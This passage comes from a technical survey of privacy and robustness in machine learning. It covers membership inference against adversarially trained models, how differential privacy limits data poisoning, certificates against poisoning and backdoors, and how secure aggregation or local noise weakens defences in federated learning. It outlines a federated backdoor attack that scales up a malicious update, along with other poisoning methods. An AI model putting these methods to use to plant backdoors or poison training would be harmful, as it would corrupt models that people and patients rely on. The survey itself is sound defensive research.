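The other three aim for certified robustness. They calculate an upper limit on the error that any alteration up to size r could cause, and train the model to lower that limit. They differ in how they calculate the limit.

The usual membership attack classifies an image as training data when the model has high confidence in the correct label of the unaltered image. Song and colleagues added two attacks. The first creates an adversarial example from the image and measures the model's confidence in the correct label for that example. The second, for certified defences, uses the lowest confidence in the correct label that the proof allows under any permitted alteration.

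The table gives the accuracy of the best of these attacks on each model. Half the candidates were members, so guessing scores 50%. Yale Face contains portraits of 38 people, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

| Training | Yale Face | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| PGD-based | 68.8% | 64.5% | 75.7% |
| Distributional | 64.1% | 59.5% | 67.2% |
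| Difference-based | 65.6% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| Certified, duality | 64.5% | 50.6% | not tested |
| Certified, abstract interpretation | 67.1% | 50.8% | not tested |
| Certified, interval bounds | 76.1% | 52.7% | not tested |

The team chose each attack's threshold to give the highest accuracy, so the figures show the worst case for these attacks. The team concluded that all six defences increase the leak, but on Fashion-MNIST the certified defences reduced it. The networks trained with those defences on Fashion-MNIST classified fewer than 90% of their own training images correctly. They had barely fitted the training data, so an attacker could learn little about it from them.

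To check this explanation, the team trained a smaller network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, few enough for the duality method to fit them. Inference accuracy rose from 71.5% without the defence to 78.5% with an alteration size of 0.75/255. At 1.5/255, the network fitted the data less well, and inference accuracy fell to 72.7%.

### Alteration size, network size and a partial remedy

With PGD-based training on the full CIFAR-10 set, the leak grew with both the size of the alterations and the share of training images altered. The best attack's accuracy was 66.5% at 2/255, 72.4% at 4/255 and 75.7% at 8/255. When half the training images were altered, its accuracy was 67.2%.

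Larger networks also leaked more, because they could fit more of the altered training images. Fitting the data at 2/255 required twice as many channels (parallel image filters) per layer as the smallest network had, and fitting it at 8/255 required eight times as many. With interval bounds on Yale Face, the leak first rose with network size and then fell, because the bounds become too loose to be useful in very large networks.

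If the gap between seen and unseen records causes the leak, narrowing the gap should reduce the leak. Song and colleagues tried a penalty that keeps the network's scores for altered and unaltered images similar. On Fashion-MNIST, the penalty improved both privacy and robustness. The accuracy of membership inference against the PGD-trained network fell from 64.5% to 51.5%, and the network's accuracy on altered test images rose from 68.1% to 78.7%. However, its accuracy on unaltered test images fell from 90.9% to 87.0%. On Yale Face, the penalty also improved both privacy and robustness, but membership inference was still right 63.1% of the time, compared with 55.9% for an ordinary network.

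### Whether the early figures hold

The 2019 attacks compare every record with the same threshold, which makes them poor at finding the people most at risk. An unusual X-ray is hard to classify, so even after training on it, a model may be less confident about it than about an easy X-ray it has never seen.

LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, avoids this problem by setting a separate test for each record. The attacker trains many models, half with the record and half without, fits a bell curve to each group's confidence on the record, and checks which curve better matches the target model's confidence. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) compares the two kinds of attack on ordinary CIFAR-100 networks. A confidence threshold was right 75.6% of the time overall, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% it found only 0.08% of members,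 no better than guessing, while LiRA found 25.7%.

They then used LiRA to retest adversarial training, with 128 networks for each training method. Two of the methods added adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also makes the network resist small changes to its parameters.

| Training | CIFAR-10, members found | CIFAR-10, test accuracy | CIFAR-100, members found | CIFAR-100, test accuracy |
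|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.2% | 92.8% | 34.2% | 70.3% |
| PGD-based | 23.8% | 82.2% | 68.6% | 51.3% |
| Difference-based | 17.9% | 80.0% | 60.2% | 49.0% |
| PGD-based with AWP | 10.6% | 82.6% | 39.9% | 54.4% |
| Difference-based with AWP | 12.4% | 80.5% | 57.5% | 51.3% |

"Members found" is again the share at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The 2019 finding still holds under the stronger attack, and PGD-based training roughly doubles or triples the number of people an attacker can identify with few mistakes. Adding AWP removes most of that increase without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. Li and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can increase the leak, but that among adversarially trained models, the more robust ones don't necessarily leak more.

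The absolute figures may be too high for a carefully trained model. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) argue in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that earlier tests often overstated LiRA's success by attacking models that were overconfident on their training records, setting thresholds with data an attacker wouldn't have, or assuming that half of all candidates were members. Some of these problems apply to Li and colleagues' experiment, in which the ordinary networks classified every training image correctly and half the candidates were members.

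The share of candidates who are members strongly affects how many of the attacker's identifications are correct. Suppose only one candidate in a hundred was in the training data, and the attacker achieves the CIFAR-10 rates in the table. About 45% of the people he identifies as members would be members if he attacked the ordinary network, compared with about 71% for the PGD-trained network. Measures against overfitting could lower both figures and might narrow the difference between them, as AWP did.

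Memorisation explains membership inference better than it explains model inversion. Torp and colleagues trained a face recogniser on photos with randomly shuffled names, which it could fit only by memorising. It matched 99.6% of its training photos to their shuffled names but got almost no other photos right, so membership inference would have been easy. Yet their inversion attack failed to reconstruct the faces, because the network had not learned the visible features of each person. Adversarial training can make membership inference easier by making the model memorise more, and model inversion easier by making the model rely more on visible features.

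### When adversarial training lowers the leak

In *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, Hayes (2020) proved that training against altered inputs can either increase or reduce how much a model leaks about its training data. The proof uses records with d features that belong to class +1 or −1. Each feature follows a bell curve with spread σ, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other. The model multiplies each feature by a weight between −γ and γ, adds the results and predicts the class from the sign of the total. Hayes measured the leak as the loss gap, the average error on new records minus the average error on training records.

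For each feature, ordinary training takes the average over all n records, after reversing the sign for records in class −1. If the average is positive the weight becomes γ, and if it is negative the weight becomes −γ. An average close to zero is a close call that a single record could tip, and these close calls produce the loss gap. Adversarial training adds tipping points at r and −r, because an alteration of size r can cancel out a feature whose average is smaller than r. If r is half of μ, the tipping point at r lies closer to where the average usually falls, so with enough data close calls become more common. Hayes's formulas are

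ordinary gap = K · e^(−nμ²/2σ²)

hardened gap = K · [ e^(−n(μ−r)²/2σ²) + e^(−n(μ+r)²/2σ²) − e^(−nμ²/2σ²) ]

with K = dγσ · √(2/(πn)). Take one feature with μ = 1, σ = 10, γ = 1 and r = 0.5.

- With 400 records, the gap rises from 0.054 under ordinary training to 0.19 under adversarial training.
- With 50 records, it falls from 0.88 to 0.82.

Hardened training produces a larger gap than ordinary training only above about 110 records, because more data shrinks the ordinary gap much faster than the hardened one. If r is twice μ, the hardened gap is smaller for any number of records.

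The rule for the hardened weights, which Hayes took from earlier work by Chen and colleagues, appears to contain a mistake. When a feature's average is smaller than r, the rule reverses the sign of the weight, but a weight of zero gives the lowest worst-case error. Using zero puts the hardened gap exactly halfway between the two values in each case, at 0.12 for 400 records and 0.85 for 50, and the direction of the effect stays the same. The correction also explains why very large alterations seem to protect privacy. When r is twice μ, most of the correct weights are zero, so the model has largely stopped using the data.

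Hayes found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where he trained networks to resist alterations of up to 8/255. With 200 to 500 training images, the hardened networks resisted membership inference better than ordinary ones. With more images, both became harder to attack, but the ordinary networks improved faster. The hardened networks' advantage on small training sets does little to help a hospital consortium, because a network trained on so few images is unlikely to be accurate enough to use.

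### A bound that links hardening to ε

He, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*, tried to express the leak in terms of differential privacy. They defined a "robustified intensity" I, which compares the longest gradient any record can produce in adversarial training with the longest in ordinary training. I is usually above 1 and rises with the size of the alterations. For T training steps on N records, they derived

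ε ≈ I · (2L/(N·b)) · √(2T · log(N/δ′)),  with δ = δ′/N

L is a kind of average, over all steps, of the longest gradient in ordinary training, b is the spread of the noise in each step, and δ′ is a small number that the analyst chooses. The most one record can contribute to a step is proportional to I·L, and a larger b hides that contribution better. Setting I = 1 gives ε for ordinary training, so an intensity of 2 doubles ε.

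The noise here comes from training on random batches, whose gradients differ from the gradient of the whole dataset, whereas DP-SGD adds noise deliberately. He et al. plotted these differences, found they resembled a Laplace distribution (a bell shape with a sharp peak), and assumed they follow it exactly. Differential privacy needs noise that hides any record in any dataset, and random batches don't guarantee this. The comparison also uses the same b for both kinds of training, although altering the images may change how much the batches' gradients vary. Because ε is an upper limit, a higher value doesn't prove that more information leaks.

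Their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 support the link more directly. Membership inference succeeded more often against networks trained on inputs with larger alterations.

### Combining adversarial training with DP-SGD

DP-SGD would limit the leak whatever its cause, and in principle it works with adversarial training. The program alters each X-ray using only that X-ray and the current parameters, computes one gradient from the altered image and clips it, then adds noise to the sum of the clipped gradients as usual. One patient can still change the sum by at most C, so ε is the same as for ordinary DP-SGD with the same noise, batch size and number of steps.

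Many methods, however, train on several copies of each record, such as the original image and a few altered ones. If the program clips the gradients of five copies separately and then adds them, one patient can change the sum by up to 5C. The developer must then add five times as much noise or accept a much weaker privacy guarantee. As with noisy copies, averaging the five gradients before clipping limits the patient's contribution to C. The program must also avoid mixing patients' data before it clips, which rules out batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each image's internal values using the whole batch.

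Adversarial training and DP-SGD conflict even with one altered copy. He and colleagues' intensity measure implies that adversarial training tends to produce longer gradients, so clipping them to the same C removes more of their length. Adversarial training also needs larger networks, and DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter. A network with four times as many channels in each layer has about 16 times as many parameters, so the noise is about four times as long overall, while the clipped gradients can be no longer than before.

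The amount of computation multiplies too. A ten-step search for the worst alteration takes ten gradient calculations, plus one more to update the parameters, so each training step takes about 11 times as much computation. Searching separately for five altered copies would raise this to 55 times. DP-SGD also has to keep each patient's gradient separate until clipping it, which takes extra time or memory.

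Some methods guarantee both privacy and robustness. He and colleagues mention algorithms by Phan and colleagues with proofs of both. DP-CERT also offers both, and its use of noisy copies avoids the computation needed to search for the worst alteration. The work on these methods and on the algorithm for flat borders doesn't show that a large medical network can resist worst-case alterations at an ε of 1 to 3 and still be accurate enough to use.

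PixelDP, whose guarantee doesn't cover the training data, can even increase the leak. Song and colleagues found that it made membership inference more accurate.

### Language models

All but one of the adversarial training experiments above used images. In the exception, Song and colleagues trained a network on smartphone motion data, and adversarial training raised the accuracy of membership inference from 55.4% to 60.1%. For a chat assistant, adversarial training usually means adding hostile prompts and suitable answers to the training data. This mainly increases the influence of those prompts, which the developer may have written, so patients' letters in the training data may be less exposed than X-rays are in an image model.

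The success of membership inference against language models also depends on the stage of training. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that strong attacks can succeed against models after their first, general round of training, but that their overall success is limited. A later round on a small set of private letters is a more promising target. The attack in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares the model before and after this later round. Where the newer version predicts the wrong next word, the attack checks whether the correct word has still become more likely, which suggests that the model has seen the text. The attack requires no extra training, so a hospital could run it with little computation on an assistant before and after hardening to see whether its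 patients' letters had become easier to identify.

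## Why privacy noise limits poisoning when the server is trusted

DP-SGD makes a model harder to poison, although it can also make the model easier to fool with altered inputs. It limits how much any one X-ray can change the trained model, including a forged one. This protection is strong only when ε is small and the attacker controls few records. It also requires a trusted server to add the noise.

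### From one forged record to many

Suppose an attacker slips k forged X-rays into the training data. Let D₀ be the clean dataset, D₁ the same dataset with one forgery, D₂ with two, and so on up to D_k. Each dataset differs from the previous one by a single record. Under pure differential privacy, where δ is zero, each step therefore multiplies the probability of any set of outcomes S by at most e^ε:

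Pr[M(D_k) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D_k−1) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S]

This is the group privacy bound, and it also covers an attacker who removes records. Replacing a record counts as two steps, a removal and an addition, unless the developer calculated ε for replacements.

With ε = 0.1 and k = 10, the factor is e¹ ≈ 2.7. If training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a model that mistakes a certain child's pneumonia for a normal scan, ten forgeries can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. With ε = 8, a value common in experiments with deep networks, the factor for a single forgery is about 2,981. The chance could then rise from 1% to 100% without violating the guarantee, so the guarantee gives almost no protection against poisoning at this level.

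DP-SGD has a δ above zero, and this slack grows too. After k steps it is

δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and ten forgeries, the slack reaches about 0.13. An outcome that is impossible with clean data might then occur about 13% of the time.

### Attacks on private learners

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used the group bound to work out how many records an attacker needs. They gave each trained model an attack cost, a number that falls as the model gets closer to what the attacker wants, and averaged it over the random noise. If the cost is never negative, k poisoned records can't push this average below e^(−kε) times its clean value. To divide the cost by τ, the attacker therefore has to poison at least

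k ≥ (1/ε) · ln τ

records, rounded up. The table shows what this means for three values of ε, with δ = 0.

| ε | Largest factor, 1 record | Largest factor, 10 records | Fewest records that could cut the attack cost tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 24 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 22,026 | 3 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 5.5 × 10³⁴ | 1 |

These limits apply to the best conceivable attack, so Ma and colleagues also built real attacks. Their attacker knows the whole training set, the learning algorithm and the distribution of the noise, but not the random numbers the learner will draw. The attacker first picks the records that seem most influential, then changes them step by step in whichever direction brings the trained model closer to the attacker's goal, averaged over the noise. They attacked simple regression models, made private either by adding a random term to the quantity that training minimises or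 by adding noise to the finished parameters.

At ε = 0.1, poisoning ten of 317 artificial data points achieved little. In one test, the attacker tried to pull the model towards chosen parameters. The score the attacker was trying to minimize was still 3.43 after ten points were poisoned, compared with 1.20 when the attacker could alter all 317.

Larger attacks worked. In one experiment, again at ε = 0.1, the attacker could alter up to 100 of 310 orthopaedic patients' records to make the model classify ten similar patients with abnormal spines as normal. With both kinds of noise, the attack pushed the average loss for these ten patients, measured against the label "normal", below 0.69, the value for a model undecided between the two labels. In another experiment, at ε = 1, altering 100 of 1,598 wine records (6.3%) considerably raised the predicted quality of a poor wine.

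Still, the attacks fell well short of what the bound permits. At ε = 0.1, an attacker with 100 records could in theory cut the cost by a factor of 22,026. Ma and colleagues suggest that the learner may resist poisoning better than the bound implies, since the bound doesn't account for how the particular learner works, or that a better attack may exist. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. When they raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5, the attack came closer to the limit, so it would be unwise to rely on the gap at larger values of ε.

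### Turning private algorithms into robust ones

Statisticians have studied robust estimates, such as the median, since the 1960s. Dwork and Lei connected this work with differential privacy in 2009 (recounted in Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023, *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*). Dwork and Lei noticed that private algorithms are automatically robust to some extent, and gave a general recipe for making a robust algorithm private.

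*Privacy Induces Robustness* (Georgiev and Hopkins, 2022) quantifies this automatic robustness. If a private algorithm gives a bad answer on clean data with probability at most β, then by the group bound, it gives a bad answer with probability at most β · e^(kε) after an attacker corrupts k records, ignoring δ. The algorithm therefore tolerates roughly ln(1/β)/ε corrupted records, so it can tolerate more corruption if it fails less often on clean data.

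If 50 of a dataset's 1,000 records are corrupted, the failure rate at ε = 0.1 can grow by a factor of at most e⁵ ≈ 148, so a rate of 1 in 100,000 rises to at most 0.15%. At ε = 1, the maximum factor is about 5 × 10²¹. To guarantee a failure rate under 1%, the algorithm would then have to fail on clean data less than once in 10²³ runs.

Programmers usually make a randomised algorithm more reliable by running it several times, but each run of a private algorithm on the same records weakens the privacy guarantee. Georgiev and Hopkins point out that the best private algorithms for many statistical problems reach very low failure rates without repetition. If δ is above zero, it must also be far smaller than developers normally choose.

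This protection requires more data and sometimes more computing time. Estimating the average of d measurements to within an error α takes about d/α² records without privacy and about d/α² + d/(αε) with pure differential privacy. For d = 100 and α = ε = 0.1, that doubles the records needed from 10,000 to 20,000, ignoring constants. Georgiev and Hopkins also studied averages in which only s of the d values differ from zero. With unlimited computing time, about s · log d records are enough for an estimate that is both private and robust. Fast algorithms with very low failure rates appear to need about s² records, though the argument depends on an unproven conjecture.

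### Turning robust algorithms into private ones

Making a robust algorithm private takes more work than the reverse, because a robust algorithm's output can still reveal someone's data. The median hardly moves when a few patients' values change, but it may be exactly one patient's value. Differential privacy also has to hold for every possible dataset, whereas a robust algorithm only needs to behave well on typical ones.

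Dwork and Lei's method starts with a proposed limit on how far one record could move the robust estimate. It then runs a noisy test of whether the dataset is safely within the range where that limit holds. If the test passes, the program releases the estimate with noise scaled to that limit. Otherwise, it returns no answer. According to Asi and colleagues, this method's error can be about 1/ε times larger than that of their own method, which is a factor of ten at ε = 0.1.

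Their method gives pure differential privacy. For every possible answer t, it counts the smallest number of records that someone would have to replace before the robust algorithm returned t. Call this number len(t). The program then picks an answer at random, with

Pr[t] proportional to e^(−len(t) · ε/2)

The algorithm's actual answer requires no replacements, so its weight is 1. At ε = 1, an answer that requires ten replacements has a weight of e⁻⁵, or about 0.007.

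The program is private because replacing one patient's record changes every count by at most 1, so each weight changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The program divides each weight by the sum of the weights to get a probability, and that sum also changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Each probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε. The answer stays accurate because a robust algorithm returns a badly wrong answer only after many replacements, so that answer gets a very small weight.

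However, there may be a great many wrong answers, and their combined weight can add up. To compensate, the robust algorithm must tolerate about

(d · log R + log(1/β)) / ε

corrupted records, where d is how many numbers it estimates, R is the size of the range they may fall in and β is the permitted failure rate. For a single average this is a modest demand. For a network with a million parameters at ε = 1, it means tolerating more than a million corrupted records, so the method is of no direct use to the hospital consortium's image model.

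Asi and colleagues proved that privacy and robustness are nearly equivalent for algorithms that estimate a single number. The smallest possible error with ε-differential privacy matches, to within a logarithmic factor, the smallest possible error when an attacker corrupts 1/ε records. At ε = 0.1 that is around ten records, whether the dataset holds a thousand or a million. Research on robust statistics usually aims to tolerate more corruption than this, such as a fixed 5% of the data.

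The conversion preserves accuracy but not speed, since finding len(t) can mean searching through an enormous number of altered datasets. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins et al., 2022) independently proposed the same conversion. It used suitable robust algorithms to make the conversion run in polynomial time, which theorists count as efficient, for some problems, including estimating a bell-curve distribution in many dimensions.

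The accuracy lost by requiring a fast algorithm may sometimes be unavoidable. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies the conversion to estimating averages about which the analyst has some prior knowledge. With n records of d measurements each and unlimited computing time, privacy adds an error of about d/(εn). The paper's fast algorithm adds a further d^(3/4)/(ε^(1/2) · n^(3/4)). For 100 measurements, 10,000 patients and ε = 1, these errors are about 0.01 and 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper also gives evidence, though not a proof, that no fast algorithm that almost never fails can do better.

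### Certificates against poisoning and backdoors

For deep networks, differential privacy can instead certify individual predictions. A poisoning certificate proves that a prediction would stay the same even if an attacker had added or removed up to R training records. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives such certificates from DP-SGD. The developer trains many models on the same data, each with fresh noise, and takes a majority vote of their predictions for the test image. Since R records can change each label's probability by only a limited amount, the winning label can't change if its majority is large enough.

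The researchers tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Instead of a single pair of ε and δ, they used the full curve that gives the smallest valid δ for each ε, which yields stronger certificates. At their settings the noise in each training step behaved almost like a plain bell curve with spread σ/γ, where γ is the chance that a step uses a given record. For a choice between two labels, this implies that a prediction is safe if

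R < σ/(γ√T) · Φ⁻¹(p)

where T is the number of steps, p is the probability that a newly trained model gives the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the bell-curve conversion introduced earlier.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used σ = 3 and batches of 128 from 50,000 photographs. Eight passes through the data take about 3,125 steps, so R must be less than about 21 · Φ⁻¹(p). The prediction can withstand 26 added or removed photographs if 90% of models agree, and 48 if 99% agree. Even 48 photographs are less than 0.1% of the training set.

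More noise would enlarge the certificate if the models agreed as often as before, but noisier models tend to be less accurate and disagree more. Longer training may improve accuracy, yet quadrupling the number of steps halves R for the same level of agreement. The researchers acknowledge that such guarantees can reduce accuracy. To limit the loss, they started with a network that others had trained on a large public photo collection, then trained it on 50 varied copies of each image.

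Certification also takes a lot of computation. To be 99% confident that p is at least 0.99, a developer would have to train 459 models and see every one agree. Answering patients' queries with the vote of all these models would weaken the privacy guarantee, because every model is trained on the same records.

A backdoor attacker changes both the training data and the test image, since the trigger has to appear in each. To cover this, the researchers also added noise to the test image, as PixelDP does, and combined the two guarantees. In the bell-curve approximation, a prediction is safe if

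(R · γ√T/σ)² + (r/s)² < Φ⁻¹(p)²

where r is the size of the change to the image and s is the spread of the noise on it. With 99% agreement on CIFAR-10, an attacker who may change the image by as much as s reduces the tolerated number of training records from 48 to 44. The harder part is keeping agreement that high once the test image is noisy.

DP-SGD has been compared with deep partition aggregation, which splits the data into, for example, 100 separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on each prediction. Adding or removing a record affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. A result of 80 votes to 20 therefore survives any 29 such changes. This method protects against poisoning without privacy noise, but the models aren't private because it adds no noise.

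The 2026 work also corrects a certificate that Liu and colleagues published in 2023. Changing r records can move the sum of clipped gradients r times as far as changing one, but their proof assumed it could move the sum no further. The original certificates therefore overstated the guaranteed robustness to poisoning.

### Why the server has to see the data

All of these guarantees assume that someone applies the private algorithm correctly after the attacker has chosen the poison. In DP-SGD, a trusted server clips every X-ray's gradient, so the limit C applies to forged ones too, and the attacker can't predict the noise the server adds. If hospitals did their own clipping, a malicious one could skip it and send an update of any size.

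A trusted server still has to choose whether to limit the influence of each X-ray or each hospital. Suppose the consortium sets ε = 0.1 per X-ray and a malicious hospital contributes 500 of them. The group bound then allows a factor of e⁵⁰, which is no protection. The server could instead treat each hospital's update as one record and clip that, so that one malicious hospital counts as k = 1. But with only four hospitals, the noise needed to hide one hospital's influence might make the model too inaccurate to use.

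Either way, the server needs access to each contribution before it combines them, so its operator can read them too. If the hospitals don't trust that operator, they can hide their contributions or add noise to them themselves, but doing so can make poisoning easier.

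## Why hidden contributions make poisoning harder to stop

Hospitals that distrust the server's operator can hide their updates with secure aggregation, which reveals only their sum to the server, or add noise to each update before sending it. Both methods weaken the server's defences against poisoning. Secure aggregation leaves the server no individual updates to compare, and noise makes honest updates differ so much that a malicious one may not stand out. In theory, better ways of combining noisy updates avoid most of the extra harm, but they take too much computing time for a large network. Cryptography can let a server check updates that it can't read, but the checks require extra time, data traffic or trust.

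### Secure aggregation removes the evidence

Suppose three honest hospitals propose 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for a parameter, and a malicious one proposes 5. A server that could read all four values could take the median, 1.05. Under secure aggregation it receives only their sum, 8, and four honest updates of 2 would give the same sum. The server can't compute a median or a trimmed mean from a sum. Even if the result looks suspicious, the server can't identify which hospital to exclude.

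*Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning* (Nguyen and Thai, 2022) attributes the conflict to incompatible assumptions. Researchers who study secure aggregation usually assume that the server and the users are honest but curious, while those who study poisoning assume an honest server and malicious users. A real consortium may face both a curious server and a malicious member.

*How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan et al., 2020) shows how much damage one participant can do. The attacker trains a model with a backdoor, subtracts the current joint model from it, and scales up the difference so that it survives the averaging. If 100 participants' updates count equally, multiplying the difference by 100 moves the average by the full difference. Late in training, the honest updates are small and largely cancel out, so the new joint model is close to the attacker's. In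 the paper's experiments, an attacker who took part in a single round could immediately bring the joint model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task.

A server that can see individual updates can reject or shorten one that is 100 times longer than the rest. Secure aggregation prevents this because the server can't measure each update's length. Testing the joint model on ordinary images may not reveal the backdoor either, because it barely changes the model's output on them. Even if the server can see the updates, an attacker can evade detection by sending ones of normal length over many rounds, but the server can at least limit the length of each one.

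### Noise gives a malicious update cover

When hospitals add noise instead, the server can still read each update but learns less from it. In the table below, five honest hospitals each propose a value for one parameter and add a random number drawn from a bell curve with a spread of 1. The noise happens to sum to zero, so the honest hospitals' average is 1 with or without it.

| Honest hospital | True update | Noise | Update sent |
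|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −1.3 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.9 | +0.4 | 1.3 |
| C | 1.0 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| D | 1.1 | −0.7 | 0.4 |
| E | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

A sixth, malicious hospital sends 100. The server uses a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Without noise, it drops 100 and 0.8 and gets 1.05, so the attacker shifts the result by only 0.05. With noise, it drops 100 and −0.5 and gets 1.375, a shift more than seven times as large. The attacker could also send 2.5, which is less extreme than hospital C's honest 2.6, and still bring the result to 1.35.

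Over many rounds the noise partly cancels out, because each draw is as likely to be negative as positive, but the attacker can push in the same direction every time. After 100 rounds, the total noise is typically about ten times as large as in one round, while the attacker's total push is 100 times as large.

An attacker also doesn't have to add any noise. In *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2021), Cheu, Smith and Ullman studied this problem in protocols where each person randomises their own answer before sending it. According to Allouah and colleagues' position paper on privacy, robustness and efficiency, the study shows that even tiny coalitions can completely subvert such protocols.

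Suppose 1,000 patients are surveyed about whether they have a disease, with ε = 0.1. Each patient randomises their answer, giving the true one with a probability of about 52.5% and the opposite one otherwise. The true rate of disease therefore has only a small effect on the number of "yes" answers, and the analyst has to scale up small differences in that number to estimate the rate. If ten healthy patients skip the randomising step and all answer "yes", the estimated rate rises by about 10.5 percentage points. If they instead lie about their health but randomise the false answer as instructed, the estimate rises by only 1 point on average. An attacker who controls the message can therefore do far more harm than one who can only falsify the data behind it.

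Noise can also hinder an attacker. According to the same position paper, Naseri and colleagues found that differential privacy blocked some backdoors in federated learning but not others. In *RFLPA*, Mai, Yan and Pang (2024) tested Naseri and colleagues' methods against two other kinds of poisoning. In one, malicious participants sent random numbers with a spread of 200 as their updates. In the other, they trained on systematically mislabeled data. The table shows accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 without attackers and when 30% of participants were malicious.

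| Method | Fashion, no attack | Fashion, random updates | Fashion, wrong labels | CIFAR, no attack | CIFAR, random updates | CIFAR, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 88% | 45% | 69% | 76% | 13% | 59% |
| Trimmed mean | 86% | 71% | 73% | 76% | 47% | 56% |
| Noise added by the server | 83% | 34% | 78% | 71% | 12% | 63% |
| Noise added by each participant | 74% | 12% | 59% | 14% | 12% | 13% |

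Noise added by a trusted server improved accuracy when the labels were wrong, but not when the updates were random. Noise added by each participant gave lower accuracy than plain averaging in every column. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it left the model barely better than guessing even without an attacker, so an attacker could lower accuracy only a little further.

### An early warning from a small model

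Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, made the first theoretical study of local noise combined with robust aggregation. They relied on an existing test of whether an aggregation rule is certain to work. The test compares the scatter of the honest updates with the length of the true gradient:

√( V + 8d·C²·ln(1.25/δ) / (ε²b²) ) / ‖true gradient‖ ≤ k

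V is the variance of the updates without noise, d is the number of parameters, C is the limit on a gradient's length, and b is the number of records in each participant's batch. The limit k depends on the aggregation rule and the share of attackers. One rule, minimum-diameter averaging, averages the n − f updates that lie closest together, where n is the number of participants and f is the number of attackers the rule should withstand. Its limit is k = (n − f)/(√8·f). With five attackers among 11 participants, k is about 0.42, so the scatter of the honest updates must stay below 42% of the gradient's length.

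The noise term inside the root grows with the number of parameters, d. To offset this growth at a fixed ε, participants must increase the batch size, b, in proportion to √d. Guerraoui and colleagues calculated that ResNet-50, an image network with 25.6 million parameters, would require batches of more than 5,000 records from each participant at every step. Without larger batches, the share of attackers would have to shrink towards zero as the model grows.

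They tested the prediction on a model with only 69 parameters that recognises phishing websites. Eleven participants trained it, five of them malicious, and the server used minimum-diameter averaging. In one attack, the malicious participants sent an estimate of the honest average, shifted by 1.5 standard deviations in every parameter. The shift therefore grew with the scatter of the honest updates. The outcome depended on the batch size:

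- With 10 records per batch, noise seriously slowed training even without an attack.
- With 50 records, training coped with either noise or an attack, but the aggregation rule protected the model noticeably less well against both together.
- With 500 records, the model reached its best accuracy with noise and an attack at the same time.

The two protections were compatible, but only with ten times as much data per step as either required alone, so Guerraoui and colleagues described the conflict as an antagonism rather than an impossibility.

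Their theory supports a weaker conclusion for large models than the figure of 5,000 suggests. An aggregation rule that passes the test is certain to meet their definition of robustness, but they acknowledged that one that fails may still work. Their ε also applied to only one training step, so the guarantee for a run of 1,000 steps would be much weaker.

### A limit that no algorithm can beat

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, criticised that definition of robustness as unnecessarily restrictive. They asked instead how accurate any algorithm could be, whatever rule the server uses. In their setting, n hospitals hold m records each, and up to f hospitals, fewer than half, are malicious. Everything an honest hospital sends during the whole of training must be differentially private. The error is the amount by which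 the final model's loss on the honest hospitals' data exceeds the smallest possible loss. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they proved that

error ≥ d/(ε²·n·m²) + (f/n)·1/(ε²·m²) + (f/n)·G²

where G measures how much the honest hospitals' gradients differ from one another.

The term d/(ε²nm²) is the error added by privacy alone. It applies even if every hospital is honest, and it is large because each hospital has to hide a patient among its own m records. If a trusted server pooled all nm records, the term would be n times smaller.

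The term (f/n)·G² is the error due to robustness alone, and it remains even if nobody adds noise. It arises because the server can't always distinguish a malicious update from an honest but unusual one when hospitals treat different kinds of patients.

The middle term, (f/n)/(ε²m²), is the additional error from requiring both privacy and robustness. To prove it, Allouah and colleagues considered one hospital with private data and surrounded it with invented datasets, of which f contained only −1 and the rest only +1. Because the server cannot identify the malicious hospitals, its answer must be close to the average of every group of n − f hospitals that might be the honest one. Such an answer also reveals the private hospital's average, with a squared error only about n/f times as large as the server's. But differential privacy prevents anyone from learning that average with a squared error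 much below 1/(ε²m²), so the server's squared error must be at least about f/n times that amount.

If this term sets the limit, stricter privacy sharply reduces the share of attackers that the system can tolerate. Halving ε at a fixed error cuts that share to a quarter of its previous value.

The full bound holds under narrow conditions. The proof uses a simple task, estimating an average, and requires

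ε ≤ 1 / (4·√(2n·ln(m + 1)))

For 20 hospitals with 1,000 X-rays each, the proof holds only if ε is at most 0.015, whereas hospital consortia use an ε of about 1 to 3. Allouah and colleagues note that another proof technique would remove this limit but give a somewhat weaker bound. Their separate proof of the middle term requires only that ε be below 1. Both proofs also require δ to be within a certain range.

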